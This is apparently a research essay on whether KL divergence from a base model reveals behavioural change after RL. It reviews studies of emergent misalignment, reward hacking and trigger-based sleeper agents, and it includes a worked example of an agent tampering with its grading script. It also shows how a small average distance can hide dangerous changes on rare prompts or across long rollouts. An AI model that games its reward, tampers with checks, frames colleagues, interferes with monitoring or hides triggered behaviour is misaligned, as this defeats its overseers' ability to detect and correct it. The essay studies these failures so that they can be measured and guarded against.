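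They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four domains and then asked it general questions. Another language model judged whether each response was misaligned. In some runs, they penalised KL from the original model on the training data. In others, they left out the penalty and mixed in about 5 per cent harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses to general questions, followed by the percentage in the training domain.

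| Training data | No safeguard | KL penalty | Selected harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by more than 90 per cent in every domain, so limiting the distance on training prompts can limit changes in behaviour on other prompts. But the models also learned much less of the behaviour in the training data. The penalty could also block harmless learning. Models trained on arithmetic with swapped operators solved 30 to 38 per cent of the problems after ordinary SFT, but at most 1 per cent with the penalty. The penalty did not have this effect when the task was answering questions in Faroese.

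The runs with harmless examples are more informative about prediction. They produced about as much misalignment in the training domain as the runs without a safeguard, but far less on general questions, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Kaczér and colleagues did not report the KL distances of these models, and most of the figures come from single runs, so the comparison does not prove that the models' distances on training prompts were equal. It does show that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without spreading it as much to other prompts.

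### Penalising KL outside the training domain

The distance on training prompts may not show how far a change spreads, but a trainer can penalise the distance on other prompts directly. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna and Ed used a KL penalty to preserve models' behaviour in other domains while training them to give bad medical advice. The models gave this advice but answered general questions normally. A narrow change is therefore possible, but ordinary training in these experiments tended to produce a broad one.

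A later paper from the same project, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the general solution also needs a smaller change to the weights. The smaller update can therefore have the broader effects. They also report that a model made narrowly misaligned with a KL penalty can become broadly misaligned again after a little training without the penalty.

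A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post suggests that this is because a narrowly misaligned model has to detect whether a question is medical and switch its behaviour to match. Whenever it fails to recognise a medical question, it gives the trained answer a very low probability, and the training loss is large. A model that is always misaligned never makes this mistake. This explanation relies on SFT penalising a model for giving a low probability to a supplied answer, so it may not apply to RL.

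In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to stop the effects of narrow training from spreading. A simple KL penalty on separate data about aligned behaviour worked better than more sophisticated methods, but models that stayed better aligned gained less of the intended ability. Simply adding the alignment data to the training mix was not enough in their experiments. Kaczér and colleagues got good results from mixing in data, but they selected the examples for that purpose.

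Measurements of emergent misalignment depend on details of the experiment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that scoring the same responses with a different judge or threshold can substantially change the measured rate. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed differences in response length from the training data. A weak correlation between KL and emergent misalignment could therefore be due to poor measurement of the misalignment or to a real lack of connection.

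### Two experiments on reward hacking

Two posts from 2026 tested whether RL on a narrow kind of cheating, called reward hacking, leads to broader misconduct. A model reward hacks when it earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a test program exit early so that it appears to pass. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, used openly available models and competitive programming problems with three built-in flaws.

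The models learned about the flaws either from the prompt, which described them and told the model not to use them, or from earlier training on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as made-up blog posts, that described them. All four models learned to cheat under most KL penalty settings when the prompt described the flaws, but only the two Olmo models did when they learned of the flaws from documents.

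The effects on other behaviour were uneven. The most misaligned model in the second version, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, framed a colleague in 65 per cent of samples from a test designed to tempt it to, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 per cent of the general questions from the original emergent misalignment work. Its average misalignment rate over six evaluations was 12.8 per cent. Models in comparison runs with the flaws removed also became slightly more misaligned, so it is unclear how much of this model's score came from cheating. The larger Olmo model's score was more clearly above that of its comparison run.

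The results don't straightforwardly support the idea that a KL penalty on training prompts limits misconduct on other prompts. When the prompt described the flaws, the smaller Olmo model had an average misalignment of 4.0 per cent without a penalty and 4.3 per cent with the strongest penalty in the main comparison. It framed a colleague in 18 per cent of samples in both cases. But elsewhere in the post, Golechha and colleagues report that weaker penalties led to faster learning of the hacks and some misalignment.

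The penalty may also have changed how models cheated. With a stronger penalty, they more often reasoned as if solving the problem honestly and then cheated in the final answer. Most tokens in such a response are reasoning, so the penalty may have done more to keep the reasoning unchanged than to prevent the brief cheating. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they caution that the pattern comes from very few runs.

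In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a more varied set of coding environments, where the models had to discover the flaws themselves. They used no synthetic documents and no KL penalty. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated more often than before training in unfamiliar environments, especially ones that resembled the training environments or had an obvious score. But they often missed chances to cheat that the researchers considered easy, and they scored close to zero on almost all tests of broader misalignment. The exception was a test of interference with monitoring, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

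| | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 3 (7B, 32B), GPT-OSS (20b, 120b) | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b |
| How models learned of flaws | From prompts, synthetic documents or both | By exploration during RL |
| Environments | Programming problems with three known flaws | Varied, mostly software engineering |
| KL penalty | None to 0.02 in the main prompted runs; none with documents alone | None |
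| Broader misalignment | Inconsistent, concentrated in two tests | Almost none beyond reward hacking |

The results of the two studies differ less for GPT-OSS-120b, the only model in both. Golechha and colleagues also found little extra misalignment in this model when the prompt described the flaws. It did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. When they accidentally combined documents and prompts, it did learn to cheat, but its misalignment score fell. The clearest increases in misalignment came from the Olmo models, which had gone through less post-training before the experiment. The choice of model could therefore explain much of the difference between the studies.

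It cannot be the whole explanation for the near-zero scores. Yudelson and Ivanov found that both of their models became broadly misaligned after SFT on narrow harmful data. They suggest other possible explanations, including the variety of their environments, the lack of synthetic documents and insufficient RL. A commenter adds that the misconduct might appear only in contexts like the training prompts, and asks whether they tested for it there. Neither post reports how misalignment varied with the measured KL between the models before and after RL, so they don't show whether that distance could have predicted the different outcomes.

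### What the distance on training prompts can stand in for

When runs share the same base model, task and method of estimating KL, developers can reasonably use the distance on training prompts to compare their likely loss of average ability. A run with ten times the distance of the others deserves more testing. The results from *Retaining by Doing* suggest that comparisons across tasks are much less reliable, and that small differences between RL runs may mean nothing. The distance on training prompts also cannot replace a measurement on the prompts where a developer needs the model to stay unchanged.

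Researchers could repeat the design of *RL's Razor* but measure changes in dispositions instead of forgetting. They would train many RL models from one base with different settings, then compare each model's distance on the training prompts with how often it frames a colleague or disables a monitor. They could also measure the distance on prompts from those tests, to see which of the two distances better predicts misconduct. They could start from the checkpoints that Golechha and colleagues have released from their runs. Without such a comparison, the forgetting results do not justify treating a small distance on training prompts as evidence that a model's dispositions stayed the same during RL.

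## Can a small average hide a large difference on rare prompts?

An average can stay tiny while two models behave completely differently on prompts that are rare in the set. Suppose that a class of prompts makes up a share w of the set. Let K be the average response-level distance on that class and K′ the average on all other prompts. The overall average is then

$$D=wK+(1-w)K'$$

No KL divergence is negative, so wK cannot exceed D, and therefore

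$$K\le\frac{D}{w}$$

If a class makes up one prompt in 10,000, the distance on that class can be at most 10,000 times the average. It reaches this limit when the two models behave identically on every other prompt.

For example, if the distance is 50 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest, the average is 0.005 nats. At 50 nats, the RL-trained model's responses to that prompt are, in the geometric mean, about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable under that model as under the base. Even this ratio requires an average of only 0.1 nats per token over a 500-token response, slightly more than the 0.084 that Huan and colleagues reported for RL on mathematics problems.

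A complete change of behaviour can produce a distance much smaller than 50 nats. Suppose the base model takes some action in one of every million responses to the rare prompt, and RL makes the model take it every time without changing how it carries the action out. The distance on that prompt is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which adds 0.0014 nats to the average. An evaluator who measured an average of 0.2 nats could not tell from that figure whether this change had occurred.

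An average can also hide a large difference at one position in a response. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no function of the average distance can limit the largest distance at a single token. In their example, one prefix occurs with probability p and has a distance of 1 nat, and every other prefix has a distance of zero. As p approaches zero, so does the average, but the largest distance stays at 1 nat. They compare the copy of a model that generates text in an RL system with the copy that the trainer updates, but the argument works for any two models.

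### What a small average does guarantee

A small average does limit how often the RL-trained model can do something that the base model rarely does, counted over all prompts. Let p be the probability of some event under the base model and q its probability under the RL-trained model, with prompts drawn from the same distribution for both. The event could be that a user asks for help with a weapon and receives it. As in the earlier calculation for MATH-500, merging all outcomes into two groups can only reduce the KL divergence. This gives

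$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le D,\qquad D=\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{RL}\,\|\,\mathrm{base})$$

The table gives the largest q that this inequality allows.

| Base probability p | D = 0.02 nats | D = 1 nat | D = 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1.2% | 22% | 100% |
| One in a million | 0.29% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.15% | 5.9% | 52% |

At a distance of 0.02 nats, a one-in-a-million event can become almost 3,000 times as common, but it still happens in at most 0.29 per cent of responses. At 10 nats, it can happen in most of them. Making the event a thousand times rarer under the base model only about halves the limit at 0.02 nats, because the base probability p enters the formula through a logarithm.

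These limits are not predictions, but a model reaches them if RL multiplies the probability of every response that contains the event by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this construction in a proof about extreme rewards, discussed below.

To bound an event's rate within a class of prompts, we have to replace D, the average over all prompts, with D/w, where w is the fraction of prompts in the class. If D is 0.005 nats and the class makes up one in 10,000 prompts, D/w is 50 nats, which is enough to turn a one-in-a-million event into a certainty on those prompts. The event's rate over all prompts would still be at most one in 10,000, since that is how often the class occurs. This may be acceptable for minor errors, but a service with 100 million conversations a day could have 10,000 such events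 in that time.

The formula needs the distance over a whole response, and using a per-token figure by mistake gives a limit that is far too low. Huan and colleagues reported 0.019 for their RL model on IFEval, which is probably an average over tokens. Putting 0.02 into the formula would imply that the probability of a one-in-a-million event could rise to at most 0.3 per cent. But at 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token response has a distance of 10 nats, so the correct limit is 76 per cent. The distance can grow even larger over long agentic rollouts, which have more steps.

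KL(base‖RL), the direction Shenfeld and Chen used to study forgetting, limits new behaviour less tightly than KL(RL‖base). If an event has a very small probability p under the base model, its probability q under the RL model can reach about 1 − e^(−D), where D is the divergence, however small p is. At 0.02 nats this limit is 2 per cent, about seven times the limit from KL(RL‖base) for a one-in-a-million event.

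Both limits are relative to the base model, which may itself be a poor standard. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a base model that learned to imitate a trusted policy, such as a careful person. Successful imitation makes KL(trusted‖base) small, but the base model can still give a probability of one in a million to something the person would never do, because this adds only about a millionth of a nat. RL could then raise that probability to 0.29 per cent while staying within 0.02 nats of the base model, even though its distance from the trusted policy, KL(RL‖trusted), would be infinite. In the paper's formal setting, the RL agent can achieve nearly the maximum reward unless the KL limit is fairly tight, and the limit can loosen only extremely slowly as imitation data increases.

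### Average and maximum in trust-region methods

RL researchers met the same problem when they had to decide how far a policy may move in one update. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state; for a language model, the states are prefixes and the actions are tokens. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved that

$$\eta(\text{new})\ge L(\text{new})-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}_s(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$$

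Here η is the expected total reward, γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. L estimates the new policy's reward using the states that the old policy visits. This estimate can be wrong if the two policies act very differently in even one state, because the new policy may reach states that the old policy rarely visits. The theorem therefore uses the maximum KL over states.

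Their algorithm instead limits the average over the states that the old policy visits, because limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for every state, which is impractical. They call this a "heuristic approximation". They could test the maximum version only on cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average version but had a similar effect. This is weak evidence about rare prompts. The cart-pole policy had only six parameters, so it could hardly change in one state without changing in others, and the test measured total reward rather than behaviour in rare states.

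Two years later, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that an average is enough to limit changes in expected reward or cost. Suppose that a designer wants to keep the expected total cost, such as damage caused by a robot, below d. If an update follows their rule and its average KL(new‖old) is at most δ, the new policy's expected cost satisfies

$$J_C(\text{new})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

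The worst state still matters, because ε_C is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's next action is expected to change the total cost. The guarantee is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 1, it allows the cost to exceed d by 1,400, even though the discounted total can't be more than 100 if each step costs at most 1. Achiam and colleagues say the steps their theory guarantees would be too small in practice, so their algorithm uses an approximation.

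Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived both kinds of guarantee for language models. They use the total variation between the two policies' next-token distributions. If responses have at most T tokens and no reward is larger than ξ in size, the new policy's gain falls short of the estimate by at most

$$2\xi T(T-1)\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}^2\qquad\text{and also by at most}\qquad 4\xi\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{TV}_t\Big]$$

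The first expression uses the largest total variation at any prefix, and the second uses the expected sum of total variation along a response from the old policy. Qi and colleagues note that the second is tighter for long responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, 4,096 tokens and a maximum per-token KL of 0.0001, the classical guarantee that Li and colleagues aim to improve allows an error of 1,677. Their tightest bound in that comparison is 4.1, which is still larger than the maximum reward of 1.

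A small average distance can therefore limit the change in an expected reward or cost of bounded size, but not how much the model's behavior changes in a particular state. These theorems also cover only a single update, and many small updates can still take a model far from its base.

### χ² divergence and caps on the probability ratio

KL is insensitive to rare events because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The χ² divergence uses the ratio itself:

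$$\chi^2(\mathrm{RL}\,\|\,\mathrm{base})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathrm{RL}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

A stricter option is to cap the ratio so that no response becomes more than c times as probable as it was under the base model. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, all three measures are Rényi divergences. KL has order 1, ln(1 + χ²) has order 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio has infinite order. The value never falls as the order rises, so the same numerical limit becomes stricter.

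A limit on χ² keeps q at or below p + √(χ²p(1−p)), and a cap keeps it at or below cp. The table applies these formulas to an event with a base probability of one in a million.

| Quantity limited | Largest q at 0.02 nats | Largest q at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL(RL‖base) | 0.29% | 76% |
| ln(1 + χ²) | 0.014% | 15% |
| ln(largest ratio) | 0.0001% | 2.2% |

Averaging over prompts dilutes χ² as much as KL, but χ² starts from a much larger value. Suppose RL raises the probability of an action from one in a million to one half on one prompt in 10,000. KL(RL‖base) on that prompt is 6.2 nats, which adds 0.0006 to the average. The χ² divergence is about 250,000, which adds 25. A cap that applies to every prompt avoids this dilution because it doesn't involve an average.

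A cap on the probability ratio also restricts useful learning. If the base model solves a problem one time in ten, RL can't make it reliable without a ratio of at least 10. A cap of 10 would allow this and still keep a one-in-a-million action at or below one in 100,000, but it would also prevent the model from learning to reliably use a correct method that it currently finds once in 10,000 attempts. The restriction is more severe for long responses, because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. At 0.02 nats per token, the typical ratio for a 500-token response is about 22,000, so a cap low enough to block rare harmful actions might also block ordinary changes of style.

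Many RL systems already use a rule that resembles a cap. In proximal policy optimization (PPO) and variants such as GRPO, training stops encouraging a change once the ratio between a token's new and old probability leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues criticise this rule because it depends on a single sampled token. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 triggers the rule even though very little probability moves, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.80 does not, because the ratio is 0.81. They propose limiting an estimate of the divergence instead, partly because rare tokens help the model explore.

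PPO's tight limit on rare tokens is an advantage for someone worried about rare harmful behaviour. But this limit compares the model with a recent version of itself, not with the base model. At 20 per cent per update, a token's probability can rise from one in a million to one half in 72 updates.

The case for using χ² in practice is promising but limited. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model trained on a fixed set of human preferences from exploiting errors in the learned reward. Their alternative changes one line of a standard training method and has a guarantee that depends on the average probability ratio, which is χ² plus one.

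Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared KL and χ² penalties by training policies on flawed rewards and then measuring the true reward. The base language model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a gap smaller than the variation between KL runs. χ² did better than KL in all four of the other environments, which included simulated traffic and insulin dosing, when the penalty compared how often policies visited each state and took each action there. It did better in only one when the penalty compared action probabilities state by state. These scores are averages, so they don't directly test whether χ² prevents rare failures.

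### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Whenever the base model's reward distribution is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. These policies behave almost exactly like the base model but occasionally produce a response with an enormous reward.

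Suppose the base model's probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that raised the probability of a reward above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to one in 1,000 would increase its average reward by at least 10, and its distance from the base model would be 0.02 nats. A policy that instead raised the probability of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 would also gain at least 10, but its distance would be only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of a reward above t were e^(−t), which is light-tailed, raising the same probabilities to the same levels would put each policy about 10 nats from the base model.

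A χ² penalty would treat the two policies in the opposite way, because for the 1/t³ tail, χ² is about one million for the first policy and 100 million for the second. If the standard deviation of the base model's rewards is finite, the average reward can change by at most √χ² times that standard deviation, so a small χ² does rule out this kind of exploitation.

If the extreme rewards are errors, a policy can earn them without becoming more useful. Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. If usefulness is light-tailed and the error makes the measured reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose measured reward grows without limit while their average usefulness approaches a value no higher than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they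 also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy arbitrarily useful.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, which means light-tailed. So did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

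A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also found none that would raise the average reward much without a large KL divergence. If the chat model produced the best sequence 1 per cent of the time, its KL divergence from the original would be over 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out extreme rewards elsewhere.

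The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it does not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training process, and that a bounded reward prevents the problem. Much RL on mathematics and code uses a bounded reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the limits on event probabilities in the tables above still apply.

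Even light-tailed errors may not be safe. Other researchers had earlier found in experiments that optimising a learned reward too far made models less useful. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the errors are not independent of usefulness.

In follow-up work, Zhang and colleagues show that capping a Rényi divergence of order above 1 restores a finite bound on the reward for a family of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model, higher-order divergences also kept the measured reward closer to a more reliable reward than KL did.

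### Models that misbehave only on a trigger

Language models can be trained to behave very differently on a narrow set of prompts. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training, including RL, did not reliably remove this behaviour. If no prompt in an evaluation set mentions 2024, the responses with inserted flaws do not contribute to the measured distance.

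Anna and Ed provide a second example. They trained a model to give bad medical advice, with a KL penalty that kept its other behaviour close to the original model's. If medical questions were rare in an evaluation set, the model's average distance from the original could be small even though it gave dangerous answers to those questions.

These models prove that the average distance can be small even when the distance on prompts that meet a specific condition is large. They don't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers chose the condition and used SFT to train the models on examples of the behaviour.

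### Would ordinary RL produce such a change?

There are good reasons to doubt that a small average hides a large difference on rare prompts. The same weights produce the responses to all prompts, so a large change on one kind of prompt will usually affect others. The experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that training tends to find general changes more easily than narrow ones. And rare prompts seldom appear in RL, so the model has little opportunity to learn special behaviour for them.

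A calculation supports the second reason. Suppose that an RL run generates a million responses, one prompt in 10,000 belongs to the rare class, and the base model takes a harmful action in one of every million responses to those prompts. The run would include about 100 responses to such prompts, and the chance that even one contained the action would be about one in 10,000. RL can't directly reward an action that never appears in the responses, so direct reward is unlikely to produce the most extreme cases that the D/w limit allows, where a nearly impossible action becomes certain on a few prompts and nothing else changes.

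The calculation is very different if the situation is rare but the action is not rare within it. If the base model took the action in 5 per cent of responses to those prompts, the run would include about five examples. GRPO would reinforce those examples if they earned a higher reward than the other responses to the same prompts.

Prompts that are rare in the evaluation set may be common in training. A developer might train a model mostly on coding tasks in which it can run programs, then average the distance over ordinary chat, where such tasks make up one prompt in 10,000. RL would have had plenty of opportunity to change the model's behaviour on those tasks. A small w does not imply little training signal, because w is the frequency of these prompts in the evaluation set.

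RL experiments on reward hacking show a moderate form of this dependence on context. Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat, and the cheating carried over mainly to environments like the training ones and hardly at all to broader misconduct. The researchers deliberately built flaws into the training environments but did not train the models to recognise a trigger. The models' behaviour came to depend on context because cheating earned reward in some environments.

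Two models with nearly the same weights can also make very different predictions on some tokens. Some language models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. According to Li and colleagues, tiny numerical differences between two copies of such a model can change which experts it uses, and so cause large jumps in token probabilities. In their example, a token has a probability of 0.9 in one copy and 0.001 in the other. This difference is unintended and was not learned through RL, and there is no reason to expect it to be harmful.

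A dangerous change on rare prompts may not require a distance much larger than the average. At 0.02 nats per token and 500 tokens per response, the average distance is 10 nats per response. Making a one-in-a-million action certain takes 13.8 nats, only 1.4 times the average. Most of the 10 nats probably comes from harmless changes in wording and reasoning, but the average does not show how much. The two reasons for doubt are therefore most convincing when the average per response is very small, perhaps a few thousandths of a nat, and much less reassuring for a typical RL run whose per-token distance looks small.

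Developers can investigate whether ordinary RL concentrates its changes on a few prompts. They could measure the response-level distance separately on many thousands of varied prompts and compare the largest values with the average. If few prompts exceeded the average by more than a factor of ten, a hidden difference of 10,000 times the average would seem much less plausible, although the test would still miss any trigger that wasn't in the set.

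## What happens to the distance over long agentic rollouts?

The same per-token distance adds up to a much larger total over a long rollout than over a short answer. A chat model often replies in a few hundred tokens, while an agent fixing a software bug may write tens of thousands across dozens of tool calls.

If RL changes only the opening of a response, the per-token average shrinks as the response gets longer. For example, if the opening accounts for 5 nats and the two models agree on everything after it, the total stays at 5 nats at any length. The table compares this case with a steady 0.002 nats per token.

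| Where the models differ | Response length | Total (nats) | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, equally | 200 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Everywhere, equally | 50,000 | 100 | 0.002 |
| Only in the opening | 200 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Only in the opening | 50,000 | 5 | 0.0001 |

A change of 5 nats makes a typical response about 148 times as probable under the RL-trained model as under the base. Over 50,000 tokens, the same change adds only 0.0001 nats to the per-token average, which an evaluator could mistake for noise.

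A steady drift of 0.002 nats per token adds up to more than 13.8 nats over any rollout longer than 6,900 tokens. Making a one-in-a-million action certain takes only 13.8 nats, so the total distance cannot rule out such a change.

RL can also make rollouts longer. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the average rollout of a tool-use model grew from 10,700 to 18,300 tokens and from 13.4 to 19.3 turns over 100 steps of RL. At 0.002 nats per token, this growth alone would raise the total per rollout from 21 to 37 nats. According to the report, the trend partly reflects which tasks were in each batch, so the growth on any one task may differ.

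### A change in the first two tokens

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found a case where the change from RL was concentrated in the opening of the answer. They studied Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, with RL applied directly to the pretrained models. On the RL-trained models' answers to MATH-500 problems, the KL divergence between the base and RL-trained models, measured in both directions, peaked within the first two tokens. After that, the two models made similar predictions given the same preceding text.

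The researchers then gave the base models an opening and let them continue, without changing any weights. For Olmo, the opening was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". These two tokens raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the RL-trained model. For Qwen, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent, again about as high as after RL.

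Wang and colleagues found these openings without the correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the base model was likely to write, sampled 16 answers after each one on 30 training problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often.

RL makes the same openings more common, raising the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Grouping responses only by whether they start with the cue gives a lower bound on KL(RL‖base) of 0.68 nats for Olmo and 1.20 for Qwen. Olmo's responses with the cue averaged 6,700 tokens. Spread over that length, 0.68 nats is only 0.0001 nats per token, even though the change in how often responses start with the cue can account for most of the gain in accuracy.

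Although the distance per token peaks at the opening, most of the total could come from later tokens. If the models differed by only 0.001 nats at each later token, those tokens would add another 6.7 nats, ten times the cue's contribution. But further tests suggest that the opening matters most for accuracy. When the base Olmo model continued from openings the RL-trained model had written, it was about as accurate as the RL-trained model. RL with the cue already in place added little.

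Two tokens can have such a large effect because the base model has learned what usually follows them. In one stage of Olmo's training data, "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeating a shortened version of the training stage. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.4 per cent without the replacement. The opening thus selects a kind of text that the base model has already learned to continue. RL can change the course of a response by making that opening more likely, without much changing how the model continues from it.

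The effect depends on when the token appears. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's answers gave an accuracy of 69 to 71 per cent. Inserting it at the start of any of the next four paragraphs gave 23 to 30 per cent, below the 38 per cent without it. A KL value measures how much a token's probability changed, but not how much the rest of the response depends on that token.

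Openings also affect how the base model responds to harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues started its responses with "Okay" and a comma, it gave harmful answers to 42.4 per cent of these requests. With the reasoning cue, which also contains "Okay" but has different punctuation and spacing, the figure was 0.2 per cent. The researchers chose both openings, so the result does not show that RL would make the first one more likely.

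The findings may not apply to every RL run. Both base models had only been pretrained, and longer training pipelines may teach abilities that no opening can bring out. None of the cues the researchers tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Sparse but Critical*, the tokens that accounted for the gains from RL were spread through the response.

### Actions that lead to new situations

An agent's actions change what it sees next. If it opens a file, the contents become part of the prefix for every later decision. The chain rule still applies to the whole rollout. Given the same history and action, the environment's reply has the same probability whichever model is acting, so the reply adds nothing to the KL divergence. Only the tokens the model writes contribute, but the replies determine the situations in which it writes them.

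For example, suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug or open the script that grades its work. The base model opens the script in 1% of rollouts and the RL-trained model in 50%. Once the script is open, the base model tampers with it 1% of the time and the RL-trained model 90%. The table shows KL(RL‖base) at each decision, weighted separately by how often each model's rollouts reach that decision.

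| Who writes the rollouts | Opening the script | Tampering with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.61 | 0.04 | 1.65 |
| RL-trained model | 1.61 | 1.91 | 3.52 |

The difference in tampering almost disappears in the base model's rollouts, because the script is rarely open in them. But RL has raised the overall rate of tampering from 0.01 per cent of rollouts to 45 per cent. An evaluator who scores both models on the base model's rollouts will mostly miss this increase, which would show up in rollouts from the RL-trained model.

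Comparing the models one position at a time can mislead an evaluator even on the RL-trained model's rollouts, because the two models may agree closely in a situation that only one of them often reaches. In Wang's experiment, the base Olmo model continued much like the RL-trained one after the cue, but without the cue it usually started differently and solved far fewer problems.

*Critical-State RL* (2026) addresses a similar problem in training agents to use tools. One way to evaluate an update is to let the new model make one selected tool call while the old model makes the rest. In a full rollout, the new model makes every call, so changes in the other calls can also affect the result. The paper uses the chain rule and Pinsker's inequality to bound the error from ignoring those changes.

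### Measurements on multi-turn tasks

Published values of KL between a base model and its RL-trained version over complete tool-use rollouts are hard to find. The closest measurement is in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), which compares agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands. The researchers kept each history fixed and measured how improbable the recorded actions were under the base model. The average negative log-likelihood was 12.20 for the RL-trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base agent's, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. They conclude that individual actions after RL remain plausible under the base model.

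The paper describes these as per-token figures, but they are too large for that if they are in nats, since a model that guessed at random among 150,000 tokens would average only 11.9 nats per token. They may instead be totals over whole actions. The figures aren't KL divergences either, because KL(RL‖base) also requires the RL-trained model's own log-probabilities for its actions. If RL made the agent more predictable, the divergence would be larger than the gap of about 2 between the two averages.

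Individually plausible actions can still add up to an unusual rollout. A distance of 2 nats per action would total 40 nats over 20 actions. So the paper's comparison of how likely complete rollouts are under each model is closer to what a safety evaluator needs. Averaging the log-ratio for complete rollouts over the RL-trained agent's own runs would estimate KL(RL‖base).

Low KL late in a rollout can be a sign of failure. *TurnOPD* (2026) studied training a student agent to match a teacher, and measured KL(student‖teacher) at each turn. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, failed rollouts often had lower KL than successful ones, especially in later turns, because the failed agents had fallen into loops and the repeated text was easy for both models to predict. On a search task, failed rollouts had higher KL than successful ones. In a comparison of an RL-trained agent with its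 base, an agent stuck for thousands of tokens could likewise lower the per-token average without behaving any more like the base.

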